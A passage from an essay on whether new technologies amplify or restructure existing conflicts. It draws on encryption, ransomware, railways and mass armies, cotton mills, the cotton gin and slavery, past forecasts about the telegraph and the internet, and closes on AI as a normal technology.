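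More serious discoveries followed. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected some cryptography in current use. The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they did not identify the vulnerable systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin's price had fallen sharply during the week.

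Users can respond by switching to other encryption systems, as they have before. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the American government has given its agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. But switching protects only new messages. The NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and stronger encryption can't protect the copies they already have. The user's advantage is therefore less secure than the arithmetic of key lengths suggests for secrets that have to last for decades.

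### Old disputes over privacy, new victims of extortion

Governments were opening letters long before anybody encrypted an email, so the dispute over private messages is older than encrypted email. Encryption changed the best strategies on both sides and made it harder to settle the dispute without companies such as Apple, but it did not displace the state. Tax collection fits strong amplification better than enthusiasts expected, since the same authorities stayed in charge and some acquired better records than they had with cash.

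Ransomware is restructuring on almost any definition. It turned a strategy that had rarely been profitable into an industry, and it brought together parties who would otherwise have had nothing to do with each other. Weak amplification is still consistent with it, because criminals have always wanted money and extortion is very old. In April 2022 a Russian-speaking gang called Conti locked computers at Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million, later $20 million. The government refused to pay. It had to suspend its online systems for taxes and customs, and in May the new president declared a national emergency. Conti had no earlier quarrel with Costa Rica and needed nobody inside the country to carry out the attack.

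## Railways, factories and the cotton gin: whose work power depends on

A technology can restructure a society by changing how much its rulers and owners need other people's cooperation. Unlike Conti, a king in 1870 who wanted to attack another country needed the help of hundreds of thousands of his subjects, and they could ask for something in return. This effect is easier to see in technologies for fighting and making things than in technologies for sending messages.

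Recruits can demand from a ruler at most what their help adds to the ruler's gains. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Ruler's gain with a mass army | Ruler's gain without one | Most the recruits can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before railways | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| With railways | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| With railways and precise missiles | 150 | 140 | 10 |

The missiles cost the ruler nothing in this example, but they take away nearly all of the recruits' leverage. Some writers expect advanced AI to do the same to workers in general. Even in the middle row, the recruits get something only if enough of them join in refusing to serve, because an army can easily replace or shoot a lone conscript who refuses.

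### Railways and the size of armies

Before railways, soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but somebody had to carry their supplies. Most armies took food from the countryside, so the land they crossed limited their size. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) tested whether railways removed this limit, using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000.

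| Years of war in the | Average size of forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th century | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th century | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th century | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th century | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues find no general increase in army size after 1789, although historians often date the mass army to the French Revolution, whose leaders declared in 1793 that anyone could have to fight for the nation. France had 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak, but they made up only 2.7 percent of the population, and the share dropped to 1.7 percent the next year. It passed 15 percent in the First World War.

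The increase came after 1859, when France became the first country to make serious use of railways in a war. From then on, the great powers' wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of a country's track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and most of the jump in army size after 1859 disappears after accounting for track. About half of the jump in the share of the population serving in the military remains, though, so something besides track probably helped governments call up so many people. Nationalism is a likely candidate. Literacy, which Onorato and colleagues use as a rough measure of nationalism, was associated with larger armies only in countries that also had a lot of railway.

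Dan Bogart found that governments expecting a war tended to take over their railways but not to lay more track. Onorato and colleagues cite this as evidence against the possibility that countries built railways because they wanted to move large armies. They also compare the British army with the British navy, which had no use for trains at sea. Between 1813 and 1917, the navy grew by a little over 150 percent and the army by 1,231 percent. National wealth and patriotism should have helped both grow. The comparison isn't perfect, because Britain also needed soldiers in France more than it needed sailors during the First World War.

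After 1970, roughly when modern cruise missiles appeared, the great powers' wartime forces shrank by more than a million on average. A government that can hit a distant target precisely has less reason to send a large army. The evidence that missiles shrank armies is much weaker than the evidence on railways. The great powers have fought few large wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons may have discouraged them. The link with cruise missiles also disappears when Onorato and colleagues leave out the two world wars, while the link with railways mostly remains. Russia has many missiles but still called up 300,000 reservists in 2022 for its war in Ukraine.

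Railways also changed who had to serve. Several states had conscripted the poor long before 1789, but until 1872 a Frenchman with money could pay someone to take his place. Onorato and colleagues find that more railway track was associated with universal conscription, which didn't let people buy their way out, but not with conscription in general. They argue that an army of millions had to recruit from nearly every class.

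### What soldiers got in return

A soldier who serves in return for a promise faces a commitment problem, because the ruler will need him less after the war and can't easily bind himself to keep his word. In April 1917 the German emperor promised that after the war he would reform Prussia's voting system, which gave the rich far more weight. Prussian conservatives then blocked the reform until the army was close to collapse. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in February 1918, while it still needed soldiers at the front.

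Taxes are one measure of what people got. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that mass mobilisation led people to demand higher taxes on the rich, since the state was already taking the labour and lives of everyone else. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared inheritance taxes over two centuries and found very strong evidence that mobilisation for war raised them, but little evidence that extending the vote did. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez, who studied wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served, reached a similar conclusion about income tax, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

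Big wars also leave big debts, which is the main difficulty with this argument. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, notes that some countries' debts passed 150 percent of a year's national output. He uses a simple election model to show that debt alone could raise taxes on the rich. If incomes are unequal enough, a politician who needs revenue loses fewer votes for each pound raised by taxing the wealthy, whatever anyone thinks about fairness. Comparing countries that fought with countries that didn't can't separate the two explanations, because those that conscripted the most also tended to borrow the most.

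Tchaouchev therefore compares places within one country, since they all shared the same debt. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War to parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For each percentage point increase in a constituency's death rate among conscripts, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who normally opposed them. This is good evidence that sacrifice mattered separately from debt, though Tchaouchev thinks debt probably mattered too.

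It is weaker evidence for leverage, because by 1925 the government no longer needed those men at the front. Their families felt a sense of unfairness and had to seek redress through elections. Such anger didn't always push voters in the same direction. Tchaouchev cites research on Germany in which places with more war deaths gave more votes to the extreme right. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and argue that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

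People have fought since ancient times over who should pay for wars, so the tax disputes were not new. But railways restructured the conflict, because governments came to need a much larger part of the population, including people who used to buy their way out of military service. How much those people then received depended heavily on whether they could vote, and for whom.

### Electricity and the armies behind the army

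Railways had a direct military use that generals could see within a few years. Electricity affected military power more slowly and in more places. In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe use electricity as their main case to argue that general-purpose technologies usually have broad and delayed effects on military power, partly through higher productivity in the civilian economy. They expect these effects to favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology.

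The military uses of electricity arrived over many decades. Armies used the telegraph in the 1850s, warships carried electric searchlights a few decades later, and in 1905 a Japanese ship reported the approach of the Russian fleet by radio before the battle of Tsushima. Radar became important only around 1940. Some of the largest effects were far from any battlefield. Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity, so the dams that the United States built on the Columbia River in the 1930s helped it make the aluminium for its bombers in the 1940s.

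A country could also know all about a technology and still be unable to make enough of it. Before 1914 Britain bought most of its magnetos, which make the spark in a petrol engine, from Germany. It then had to build an industry quickly to keep its lorries and aircraft running.

Ding and Dafoe chose electricity because it is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, but one technology can't establish a general rule. Nuclear weapons, for instance, changed military calculations within a few years. Still, Ding and Dafoe's argument is a reason not to judge a technology's military importance by its first few weapons. Electricity also makes a ruler depend on more people, since a government that fights with aircraft and radios needs engineers, factory workers and power stations as well as soldiers. For military power, electricity looks like amplification for countries that already had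 strong industry and restructuring for those that found themselves relying on an enemy's suppliers.

### Weavers, spinners and mill owners

Factory machinery could raise or lower the value of a worker's cooperation, and in the British cotton industry it did both within fifty years. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. Merchants then had far more yarn than the available weavers could turn into cloth. In the good years before 1800, weavers working at home on handlooms could reportedly earn 40 shillings in a four-day week. The power loom then mechanized weaving too, and no one at later stages of production needed the displaced weavers in the same way.

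Acemoglu and Johnson use this history to restate the argument of their 2023 book, *Power and Progress*. They think workers share in the gains from machinery when it creates new tasks for people, instead of only taking over old ones, and workers have enough power to claim part of the proceeds. British workers had little power. Fewer than 10 percent of men could vote before 1832, and the law banned trade unions until 1824, while employers freely agreed not to hire each other's workers. On their account, wages improved widely only after about 1850, as the railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, unions grew stronger and more people gained the vote.

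The wage figures for cotton are grim.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay (old pence) | 240 | 99 |
| Factory workers in cotton | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay (old pence) | 121 | 124 |

In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, and the factories employed about 11,000 weavers against 240,000 working by hand. That seems too few looms to have cut handloom pay by more than half. Weaving was cheap to take up and easy to learn, and people kept joining the trade while its pay fell. Crowding probably caused much of the fall in pay before 1820, and the power loom then removed any chance of recovery. Either way, an employer could easily replace a weaver who asked for more.

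Most of the argument concerns the rest of the country. Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, found that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew and the profit rate doubled. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated this with newer data and disagrees. Measuring workers' living standards means dividing their wages by the price of what they bought, such as bread, but measuring their share of national income requires dividing by the price of what the economy produced, which included a great deal of cloth that kept getting cheaper. Allen had to use the price of what workers bought for both calculations.

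With the second measure, labour's share rises from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44 percent. Profits still rose sharply, from 17 percent of income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners. Crafts thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Output per worker rose by only 16 percent between 1770 and 1820, and real earnings by 12 percent.

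Population growth is the other rival explanation. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes the stagnation to rapid growth in the number of workers, which lowered what each additional worker could earn. Paul Seabright's review of the book in the TLS (2024) makes a related point about the Middle Ages. After the Black Death, scarcity gave workers bargaining power without a union, and even feudal lords couldn't keep peasants' wages from rising substantially.

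Economists disagree about how much wages rose. Crafts lists estimates for 1780 to 1840 that run from 12 percent to more than 46 percent. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?* (2019), argue that estimates based on day wages understate what workers earned in a year, and they put the rise at 35 percent. Other critics object to the book's picture of factory life. The Cato Institute's *Power and Progress*, a hostile review, points out that people also worked long hours in fields and workshops.

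I think the critics have the better case on national wages, if only because of the timing. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men in the towns couldn't vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. New tasks and faster productivity growth fit that timing better than bargaining power does. Still, nobody disputes the handloom weavers' losses, and bargaining power may explain more about hours and discipline than about pay.

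Factories also let a few workers bring an expensive factory to a halt, a power that weavers at home had lacked. In August 1842 strikers went from mill to mill in Lancashire pulling the plugs out of the steam boilers, which stopped all the machines in a mill at once. They wanted their wages restored, and many wanted the vote. The strike collapsed within weeks, but later unions used this power much more effectively. Cotton therefore counts as restructuring. Weavers and merchants had quarrelled over pay for generations, but the fight over hours and discipline inside the mills was nearly new, because hardly any mills existed before the 1770s.

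### The cotton gin and slavery

Most of the cotton in those mills came from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. The variety that grew well inland had sticky seeds, and removing them by hand was so slow that the crop was barely profitable. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 did the job many times faster. But people still had to plant and pick the cotton by hand, so saving labour on seed removal greatly increased the demand for labour at the other steps.

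| | American cotton crop (bales) | Enslaved people in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,135 | about 700,000 |
| 1810 | 177,638 | about 1.2 million |
| 1830 | 731,452 | about 2 million |
| 1860 | about 4 million | nearly 4 million |

The crop figures up to 1830 come from Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves*, and the population figures from the American census.

Enslaved workers gained nothing from planters needing them more than ever, because the law and the whip took away their ability to refuse. This differs from the example of the ruler and the recruits, in which being needed gives people power. Planters responded to the higher value of labour by buying and selling people. Slave traders and migrating owners moved roughly a million people from the older states, such as Virginia, to the new cotton lands further south and west.

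The gin could not have done this without British demand for cotton, which came first. Acemoglu and Johnson report that Britain imported 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s and 300 million in the early 1830s. With demand and prices that high, somebody else would probably have built a similar machine within a few years. Planters also needed land, which the United States obtained by buying Louisiana from France in 1803 and by driving Native American nations out of the Southeast. Better varieties of cotton let people pick more in a day. Planters also needed laws that allowed slavery. Several northern states had begun to abolish it before 1793, and the gin did not bring it back there.

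The best evidence that the cotton gin did not inherently favour slavery comes from the years after 1865. Southern farmers kept using gins, now mostly with tenants and sharecroppers, and by 1880 they were growing more cotton than before the Civil War. The gin raised the return on whatever labour system the law allowed, which in the South in 1793 included slavery.

The cotton gin is about as close to strong amplification as any of the historical cases. Slaveholders stayed in power, the people they held stayed enslaved, and the enslaved population grew enormously. The fit isn't perfect, because cotton planters in the Deep South overtook the tobacco planters of Virginia, who made a business of selling people. South Carolina and Georgia had already insisted on protecting the slave trade when they negotiated the Constitution in 1787, so the popular story that slavery was dying out until Whitney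 rescued it overstates the gin's effect.

The national conflict over slavery was older than the cotton gin, but cotton raised its stakes. Each new territory in the West reopened the question of whether slavery could spread there, as in Missouri from 1819 and Kansas from 1854. Cotton also made southern leaders overconfident. In 1858 Senator James Hammond of South Carolina declared that nobody would dare make war on cotton, because Britain's mills depended on it. When the Civil War came, southerners held back their crop to force Britain to help them. British merchants had large stocks and found more cotton in India and Egypt, and Britain stayed out.

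The war gave enslaved people a way to refuse to work for slaveholders. Hundreds of thousands fled to the Union army, which needed labourers and, before long, soldiers. About 180,000 Black men served in it, many of them former slaves. The government initially paid them less than white soldiers. The men of the 54th Massachusetts, one of the first Black regiments, went without pay for about a year rather than accept the lower rate, and Congress voted for equal pay in June 1864.

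## What the cases can show and how contemporaries forecast them

Railways made the labour of conscripts more valuable, and the cotton gin did the same for the labour of enslaved people, but only the conscripts gained bargaining power. Comparing the cases makes such contrasts easier to see.

| Technology | Cost that fell | Who could use it | Who held the bottleneck | Strategy that gained or lost | New party? | New conflict? | Time taken |
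|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Copying a text | Anyone who could finance a press | Nobody across all of Germany | Appealing to lay readers gained | Yes, lay readers and printers | Yes, Lutherans against Zwinglians | About 70 years |
| Telegraph | Sending news quickly | Mostly merchants, newspapers and governments | Western Union, the Associated Press, British cable firms | Selling a head start lost, futures trading gained | Yes, national news services | Yes, over control of the wires | About 20 years |
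| Internet | Publishing and organising | Anyone online | Search engines and platforms | Holding attention gained, reprinting national news lost | Yes, platforms | Yes, states against foreign platforms | 10 to 20 years |
| Cryptography | Keeping a secret | Anyone with a computer | Phone makers, messaging firms, currency exchanges | Ransom gained, copying cable traffic lost | Yes, ransomware gangs | Yes, gangs against distant victims | About 40 years |
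| Railways | Supplying a distant army | Governments | Governments | Universal conscription gained | Yes, men who used to buy their way out | No, an old dispute over who pays for war | 30 to 90 years |
| Factory machinery | Spinning and weaving | Mill owners | Mill owners | Stopping a mill gained, handloom weaving lost | Yes, factory workers | Nearly, over hours and discipline | 50 to 70 years |
| Cotton gin | Removing seeds | Cotton growers | Slaveholders, through the law | Growing cotton inland gained | Hardly | No, but higher stakes | Under 20 years |

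The times are approximate. Each runs from the technology's arrival until the changes in its row were fairly clear. For cryptography, the starting point is the publication of public-key methods in 1976.

### Conditions for restructuring and amplification

When a technology restructured incentives, someone's position had usually depended on the scarcity of something the technology made abundant. The Church relied on its critics being unable to reach many people, merchants who traded on price differences between cities relied on slow news, and handloom weavers relied on the lack of a machine that could weave. Once that scarcity ended, they needed another strategy, and people who previously could not compete now could.

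Technologies more often amplified existing incentives where the leading actor relied on something the technology did not change. Slaveholders relied on the law, Chinese officials on their right to set the examinations, and tax offices on employers who reported salaries. These actors could use the cheaper tool themselves, and some could also decide who else could use it.

Controlling the bottleneck protected incumbents less than one might expect. Governments controlled the railways but still came to depend on far more of their subjects. Planters also came to need more labourers, but the law let them punish those who refused to work. A technology that makes rulers need more people seems to restructure the relationship between them only if those people can collectively refuse to cooperate.

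The Chinese government does not fit this pattern easily. Control of publishing was one of its main advantages, and the internet made publishing cheap, yet the Communist Party stayed in power. Its additional reliance on the police could explain this, but an explanation of this kind is nearly always available afterwards. The pattern would be more convincing if somebody recorded what a leading actor depended on before the technology arrived, and later compared that record with what happened.

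### Why famous cases mislead

Seven cases is a small sample, and the cases aren't independent. The cotton gin supplied the mills, the railways relied on the telegraph, and most private encryption travels over the internet.

A worse problem is that technologies that restructured a society are more likely to become famous. Suppose that 100 technologies each made something much cheaper, and that 10 of them restructured a society. Historians write well-known books about 8 of those 10 and about only 4 of the other 90. Someone who reads all 12 books will find restructuring in two-thirds of them, although the true rate is one in ten. Readers who suspect that they are living through a revolution also tend to look for an earlier one. In her afterword *Revisiting the Printing Revolution* (2013), Elizabeth Eisenstein attributes the long life of her work on printing partly to new communications technologies,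 which made people curious about precedents.

A list of technologies that restructured society can't show how often the same conditions led to little change. Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, mentions citizens' band (CB) radio, which let ordinary people in the 1970s broadcast to anyone in range. Limited spectrum and government regulation kept it from becoming a mass medium. New people could take part, which is one of the conditions that accompany restructuring, but CB radio restructured very little. Similarly, printers in Korea had metal type in the thirteenth century, but no Reformation followed there.

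### The same press after 10 and 100 years

The verdict also depends on when one stops looking. Here is printing, counted from 1450.

| | By 1460 | By 1550 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | A few workshops, mainly in Mainz | Presses in well over 100 cities |
| The Church's position | An important customer | One side in a public argument |
| Best plan for a critic of the Church | Preach, and find a protector | Publish in German, and find a protector |
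| New conflicts | None of any importance | Between Protestant groups, and over confiscated monasteries |
| Verdict | Amplification | Restructuring |

The ten-year verdict was reasonable given the evidence. According to History of Information's *Are we living through a media revolution like the one that occurred*, the first press in Italy stood in a monastery. By 1471, Church authorities were worried about what laypeople might read, but they also saw how useful the press was to the Church.

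Even a century can be too short to judge a technology's effects. Dewar quotes Eisenstein's view that the first hundred years of printing produced a bookish culture much like that of the scribes. An observer in 1550 might therefore have concluded that printing had restructured incentives in religion but amplified existing ones in scholarship. *Engines of Power* finds that electricity was also slow, taking many decades to spread through the branches of the armed forces.

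A short span makes technology look like an amplifier, but over a longer one other causes have more time to act, and people are tempted to credit technology with their effects. By 1550, for example, the Ottomans had besieged Vienna, which gave the emperor a reason to compromise with Protestant princes whose soldiers he needed.

### Descriptions that fit anything

*Techno-nerds in stove-pipe hats* (Standage, 1998) compares the telegraph with the internet and concludes that "while technology changes, human nature does not." In 1886, for example, a man named Myers tried to bribe a London telegraph operator to delay racing results so that he could bet on the winners, and there was no suitable offence to charge him with. But if motives are described as broadly as "people seek money and love", no conflict in human history counts as new.

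Broad descriptions can also hide large differences between events. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists seven great transitions, from writing to the internet, and argues that institutions could absorb each one. One of them is the exchange of crops, people and diseases that followed Columbus, which states and markets supposedly absorbed, though the Aztec state did not. Almost any event that leaves survivors will look governable when it is described at the scale of the whole world and several centuries.

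An overly narrow description has the opposite effect and makes a conflict look new. A dispute over Facebook's ranking, for example, could not have happened before Facebook existed. It helps to ask whose consent a settlement would require, because the answer is a list of actual people and organisations, which is harder to stretch than a phrase like "the struggle for power".

### When competition makes the choice

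In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a reason why a society might restructure itself around a technology even if nobody in it wanted to. He wanted to defend the sensible part of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. He thought scholars mostly used the phrase to dismiss their opponents.

Dafoe's mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, is a kind of selection. Some technologies give an advantage in war or trade to societies that adopt them and organise themselves to suit them. Rivals that hold out lose territory, customers or soldiers until they copy the leader or become insignificant. Eventually the surviving societies have similar tools and institutions, whatever their rulers intended.

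Japan fits this account well. In the seventeenth century its rulers ended the civil wars and restricted contact with foreigners, and gunmaking declined. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports. Many of the samurai who seized power in 1868 had wanted to defend the country by driving the foreigners out, but they built railways and telegraphs. In 1873 they introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's special claim to bear arms, and they eventually abolished the samurai class.

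The mechanism also helps explain why the Ottomans took up new weapons quickly and printing slowly. A sultan without cannon could lose a province within a year, but he faced no comparable penalty for lacking Turkish books, or at least none that anyone could trace to that lack. Governments that expected a war tended to take over their railways without laying more track, so in that case competition seems to have changed the institution more than it changed the technology.

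Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale they study. Someone who studies one American city hall sees officials choosing software to suit themselves, with no risk that a bad choice will lead to conquest by a rival city. Over two centuries, however, the great powers all acquired railways and mass armies.

But competition usually leaves several workable arrangements. Americans ran their telegraph privately, while the British ran theirs through the Post Office. Southern farmers grew cotton under slavery and then under sharecropping. The account also becomes circular if survival is the only evidence that an institution suited its technology. It predicts anything only if it specifies who can punish those who are slow to adapt, and how soon. Where that pressure is strong, a ruler with the very old aim of staying independent may have to change nearly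 everything else.

### The Atlantic cable and peace, 1858

On 16 August 1858 Queen Victoria sent President James Buchanan a 98-word message of congratulation through the first Atlantic cable. According to Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, the message took sixteen and a half hours, while a steamer and inland telegraphs would have needed about twelve days. New York fired a hundred-gun salute, and Tiffany's sold four-inch pieces of leftover cable as souvenirs.

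Many people expected the telegraph to bring peace, as The New Atlantis notes in a discussion of Standage's book on the subject. An 1858 editorial in the Walt Whitman Archive said that politicians could no longer stir up bitterness between England and the United States. The Boston minister Ezra Stiles Gannett preached that "men who talk together daily cannot hate or disown one another", and also thought that no government could monopolise the telegraph.

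Contemporaries were wrong about what the cable could do in the short run, since it soon failed and played no part in the *Trent* crisis of 1861. On 28 December of that year, the English diarist Henry Greville described "great suspense as to peace or war" (Civil War Notebook, *Diary of Henry Greville*, 2025). English newspapers were full of extracts from American ones "breathing fire and fury against England", which a working cable would have delivered sooner.

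The larger mistake was about who would use the cable and for what. Even after a lasting cable opened, messages were far too expensive for casual conversation between the two nations. Governments used it for diplomacy, and in 1914 the British government cut Germany's cables, which is roughly what Gannett had thought impossible.

Gannett had evidence against the forecast in his own country. North and South had been exchanging telegrams for a decade, yet they were growing more hostile. In 1856 Preston Brooks, a South Carolina congressman, beat Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts nearly to death with a cane on the Senate floor. Gannett doubted that the telegraph would strengthen faith, because people with more knowledge don't necessarily use it well. That reasoning also counted against the forecast, but he applied it only to religion.

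The sceptics did not do much better. American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* recalls that the writer Henry David Thoreau was unimpressed by such schemes in 1854. He doubted that the two countries had much to tell each other, just as he doubted that Texas had much to tell Maine, but cotton merchants had a great deal to communicate. A second piece in the Walt Whitman Archive made one of the more successful forecasts, though a mundane one. It predicted that daily news from Europe would prevent many ordinary business losses and limit wider financial disorder. Steinwender's cotton figures support the prediction about business losses, since swings in the price gap nearly vanished. The prediction about financial disorder had failed by 1873, when panics struck Vienna in May and New York in September.

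### Crypto anarchy, 1988

May (1988) predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* that computer networks would soon let people talk, trade and sign contracts without ever learning each other's names, and that this would completely change governments' ability to tax and regulate. May handed out copies at a cryptography conference that year and read the text aloud in 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group that promoted privacy through encryption.

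The technical forecasts in May's manifesto were good. May wrote that reputation would matter more in anonymous dealings than credit ratings did at the time. On Silk Road, an online drug market that opened in 2011, buyers did not know the sellers' names and chose among them by their ratings. The manifesto also warned that anonymous markets would help extortionists, 25 years before the CryptoLocker ransomware. It was too optimistic about untraceable payment, at least for bitcoin, whose public ledger helps investigators.

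May misjudged who would adapt. The FBI closed Silk Road in 2013, tax offices obtained records from currency exchanges, and most people handed their keys to a company. In *Cyphernomicon*, written about six years after the manifesto, May took pride in having foreseen anonymous email, anonymous communication and reputation-based systems. These are all capabilities, and their existence did not show whether governments had become weaker.

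A forecaster in 1988 could have checked how governments collected taxes. In the United States, employers had been deducting income tax from wages since 1943, and banks had been reporting large cash transactions since the 1970s. Most people had no way to be paid anonymously, and their employers had no reason to offer one. Anyone who assumed that tax revenue would hold steady would have been more accurate than May about revenue, but would have had no reason to expect ransomware.

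### Cyberspace without governments, 1996

In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, John Perry Barlow (1996) told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." Barlow, who had helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote it in anger at an American telecommunications law that restricted indecent speech online. In the email he sent with the declaration, he complained that the law provided for a $250,000 fine for swearing.

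Barlow was right that a great many people would gather online and that speech there would be hard to contain. But he conceded in the declaration that governments would go on ruling people's bodies, which defeated its claim of independence because a person who can be imprisoned is not independent. Courts can also reach companies' offices and bank accounts.

Two recent events had already shown this. In December 1995 the online service CompuServe blocked about 200 discussion groups for its customers worldwide because prosecutors in Munich objected to them. On 1 February 1996, a week before Barlow's declaration, the Chinese government ordered all international internet traffic to pass through channels it approved. Someone studying incentives would have started with CompuServe, which had German customers to lose, and would have expected other companies to give way for the same reason. Counting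 the fast-growing number of new users would have made Barlow's forecast look better than it was.

Government institutions also did more for online speech than Barlow expected. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecency. Section 230, another part of the same law, protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and the big American platforms grew under that protection. Agre's forecast was less dramatic and more accurate. Elon University's collection of early internet predictions quotes a 1994 article in which he called online groups "inherently political" and probably divided among themselves, so people would still have to do the hard work of building democracy. Greenberg (2016) reported in *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* that Barlow stood by his declaration.

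### Printing and the information age, 1998

James Dewar, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made the most careful of the four forecasts. He argued that the printing press was the first medium that let one person reach many, and that networked computers were the first that let many people reach many others. He reasoned that if the press had helped cause the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution, networks should bring equally deep changes. He expected unintended consequences to outweigh intended ones, and thought the full effects would take decades to appear.

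These predictions look sound, but it is hard to say what would have refuted them. Dewar also made some numerical forecasts that can be checked. He deliberately guessed low, expecting half of American households to have a computer by 2010 and 30 percent to be online, but about three-quarters had a computer and about 70 percent were online. He also mentioned a straight extrapolation in which the whole world would be connected before 2010, and he was right to distrust it, since fewer than a third of the world's people were online that year.

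Dewar, following an earlier essay by Barlow, declared that copyright would not work on networked computers. Dewar judged the technology's capability correctly, since copying did become almost free, and sales of recorded music fell for about fifteen years. But Dewar underestimated the record companies, which then licensed their songs to streaming services that made paying more convenient than piracy for many listeners.

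He firmly concluded that governments should leave the internet unregulated because countries that suppressed the press had fallen behind. The evidence for this is weak. Countries that restricted printing differed in many other ways from those that did not, and little Turkish printing followed even when the sultan approved of it. He also treated governments as the main danger to an open network and said little about private companies that might come to control what people saw.

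That possibility was plausible in 1998. Western Union had shown how a large network defeats small ones, and the economist Herbert Simon had pointed out in 1971 that plentiful information makes attention scarce. Advertisers were already paying for attention online. Dewar collected examples of the network's "dark side", including viruses, mass advertising, deliberate provocation and people who posted an enemy's address and invited strangers to harass him, but he treated them as a digression. The crude method of assuming that these abuses would grow with the number of users would have worked very well.

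### Incentives against extrapolation

Simple extrapolation worked best for quantities that many people produce together, such as tax revenue or the volume of online abuse. It could not identify a new kind of actor, because a ransomware gang or a search company has no trend line before it exists. Studying incentives would probably have worked better for predicting who would use a technology and who would resist it. The worst errors in all four forecasts were about these questions, and they were in the same direction. Each forecaster thought hard about what the technology would do for its enthusiasts and much less about how a ministry, a court or a record company would respond.

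Hindsight makes this comparison too easy. Anyone who knows the outcome can pick out the caning of Sumner or the CompuServe affair, but a forecaster at the time had to weigh them against hundreds of facts that pointed elsewhere. A fair test would need predictions derived from incentives and published before the outcome was known.

Young and Yung's 1996 warning about ransomware is one of the few such predictions in these cases. They were right about the method, but for more than a decade afterward criminals lacked a good way to collect large ransoms. A forecaster who studied the criminals' incentives in 1996 could have known to watch for a new means of payment, but could not have predicted when one would arrive.

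## Advanced AI in conflicts that already exist

The best-known argument for expecting continuity from AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They start with the institutions that earlier forecasters tended to neglect. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and under human control.

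### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing an AI method, building useful products with it and adopting those products as separate steps. A better model changes nothing in a hospital until someone builds a product around it, staff learn to use it and regulators allow it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so existing institutions have many chances to shape them.

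Narayanan and Kapoor argue for weak amplification at most, since they don't claim that the same actors will stay dominant. They admit that their thesis sounds almost tautological to anyone who accepts their account of how technology spreads. The thesis's testable claims are that organisations adopt AI slowly and that people stay in control of it.

International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) cites a Stanford report that 88 percent of organisations had adopted AI in 2025. But an organisation can count as an adopter if a few employees use a chatbot, much as a mill could buy an electric motor to turn its old shaft. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the research group gave six leading models some of its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Most workplaces therefore still seem to be reorganising slowly.

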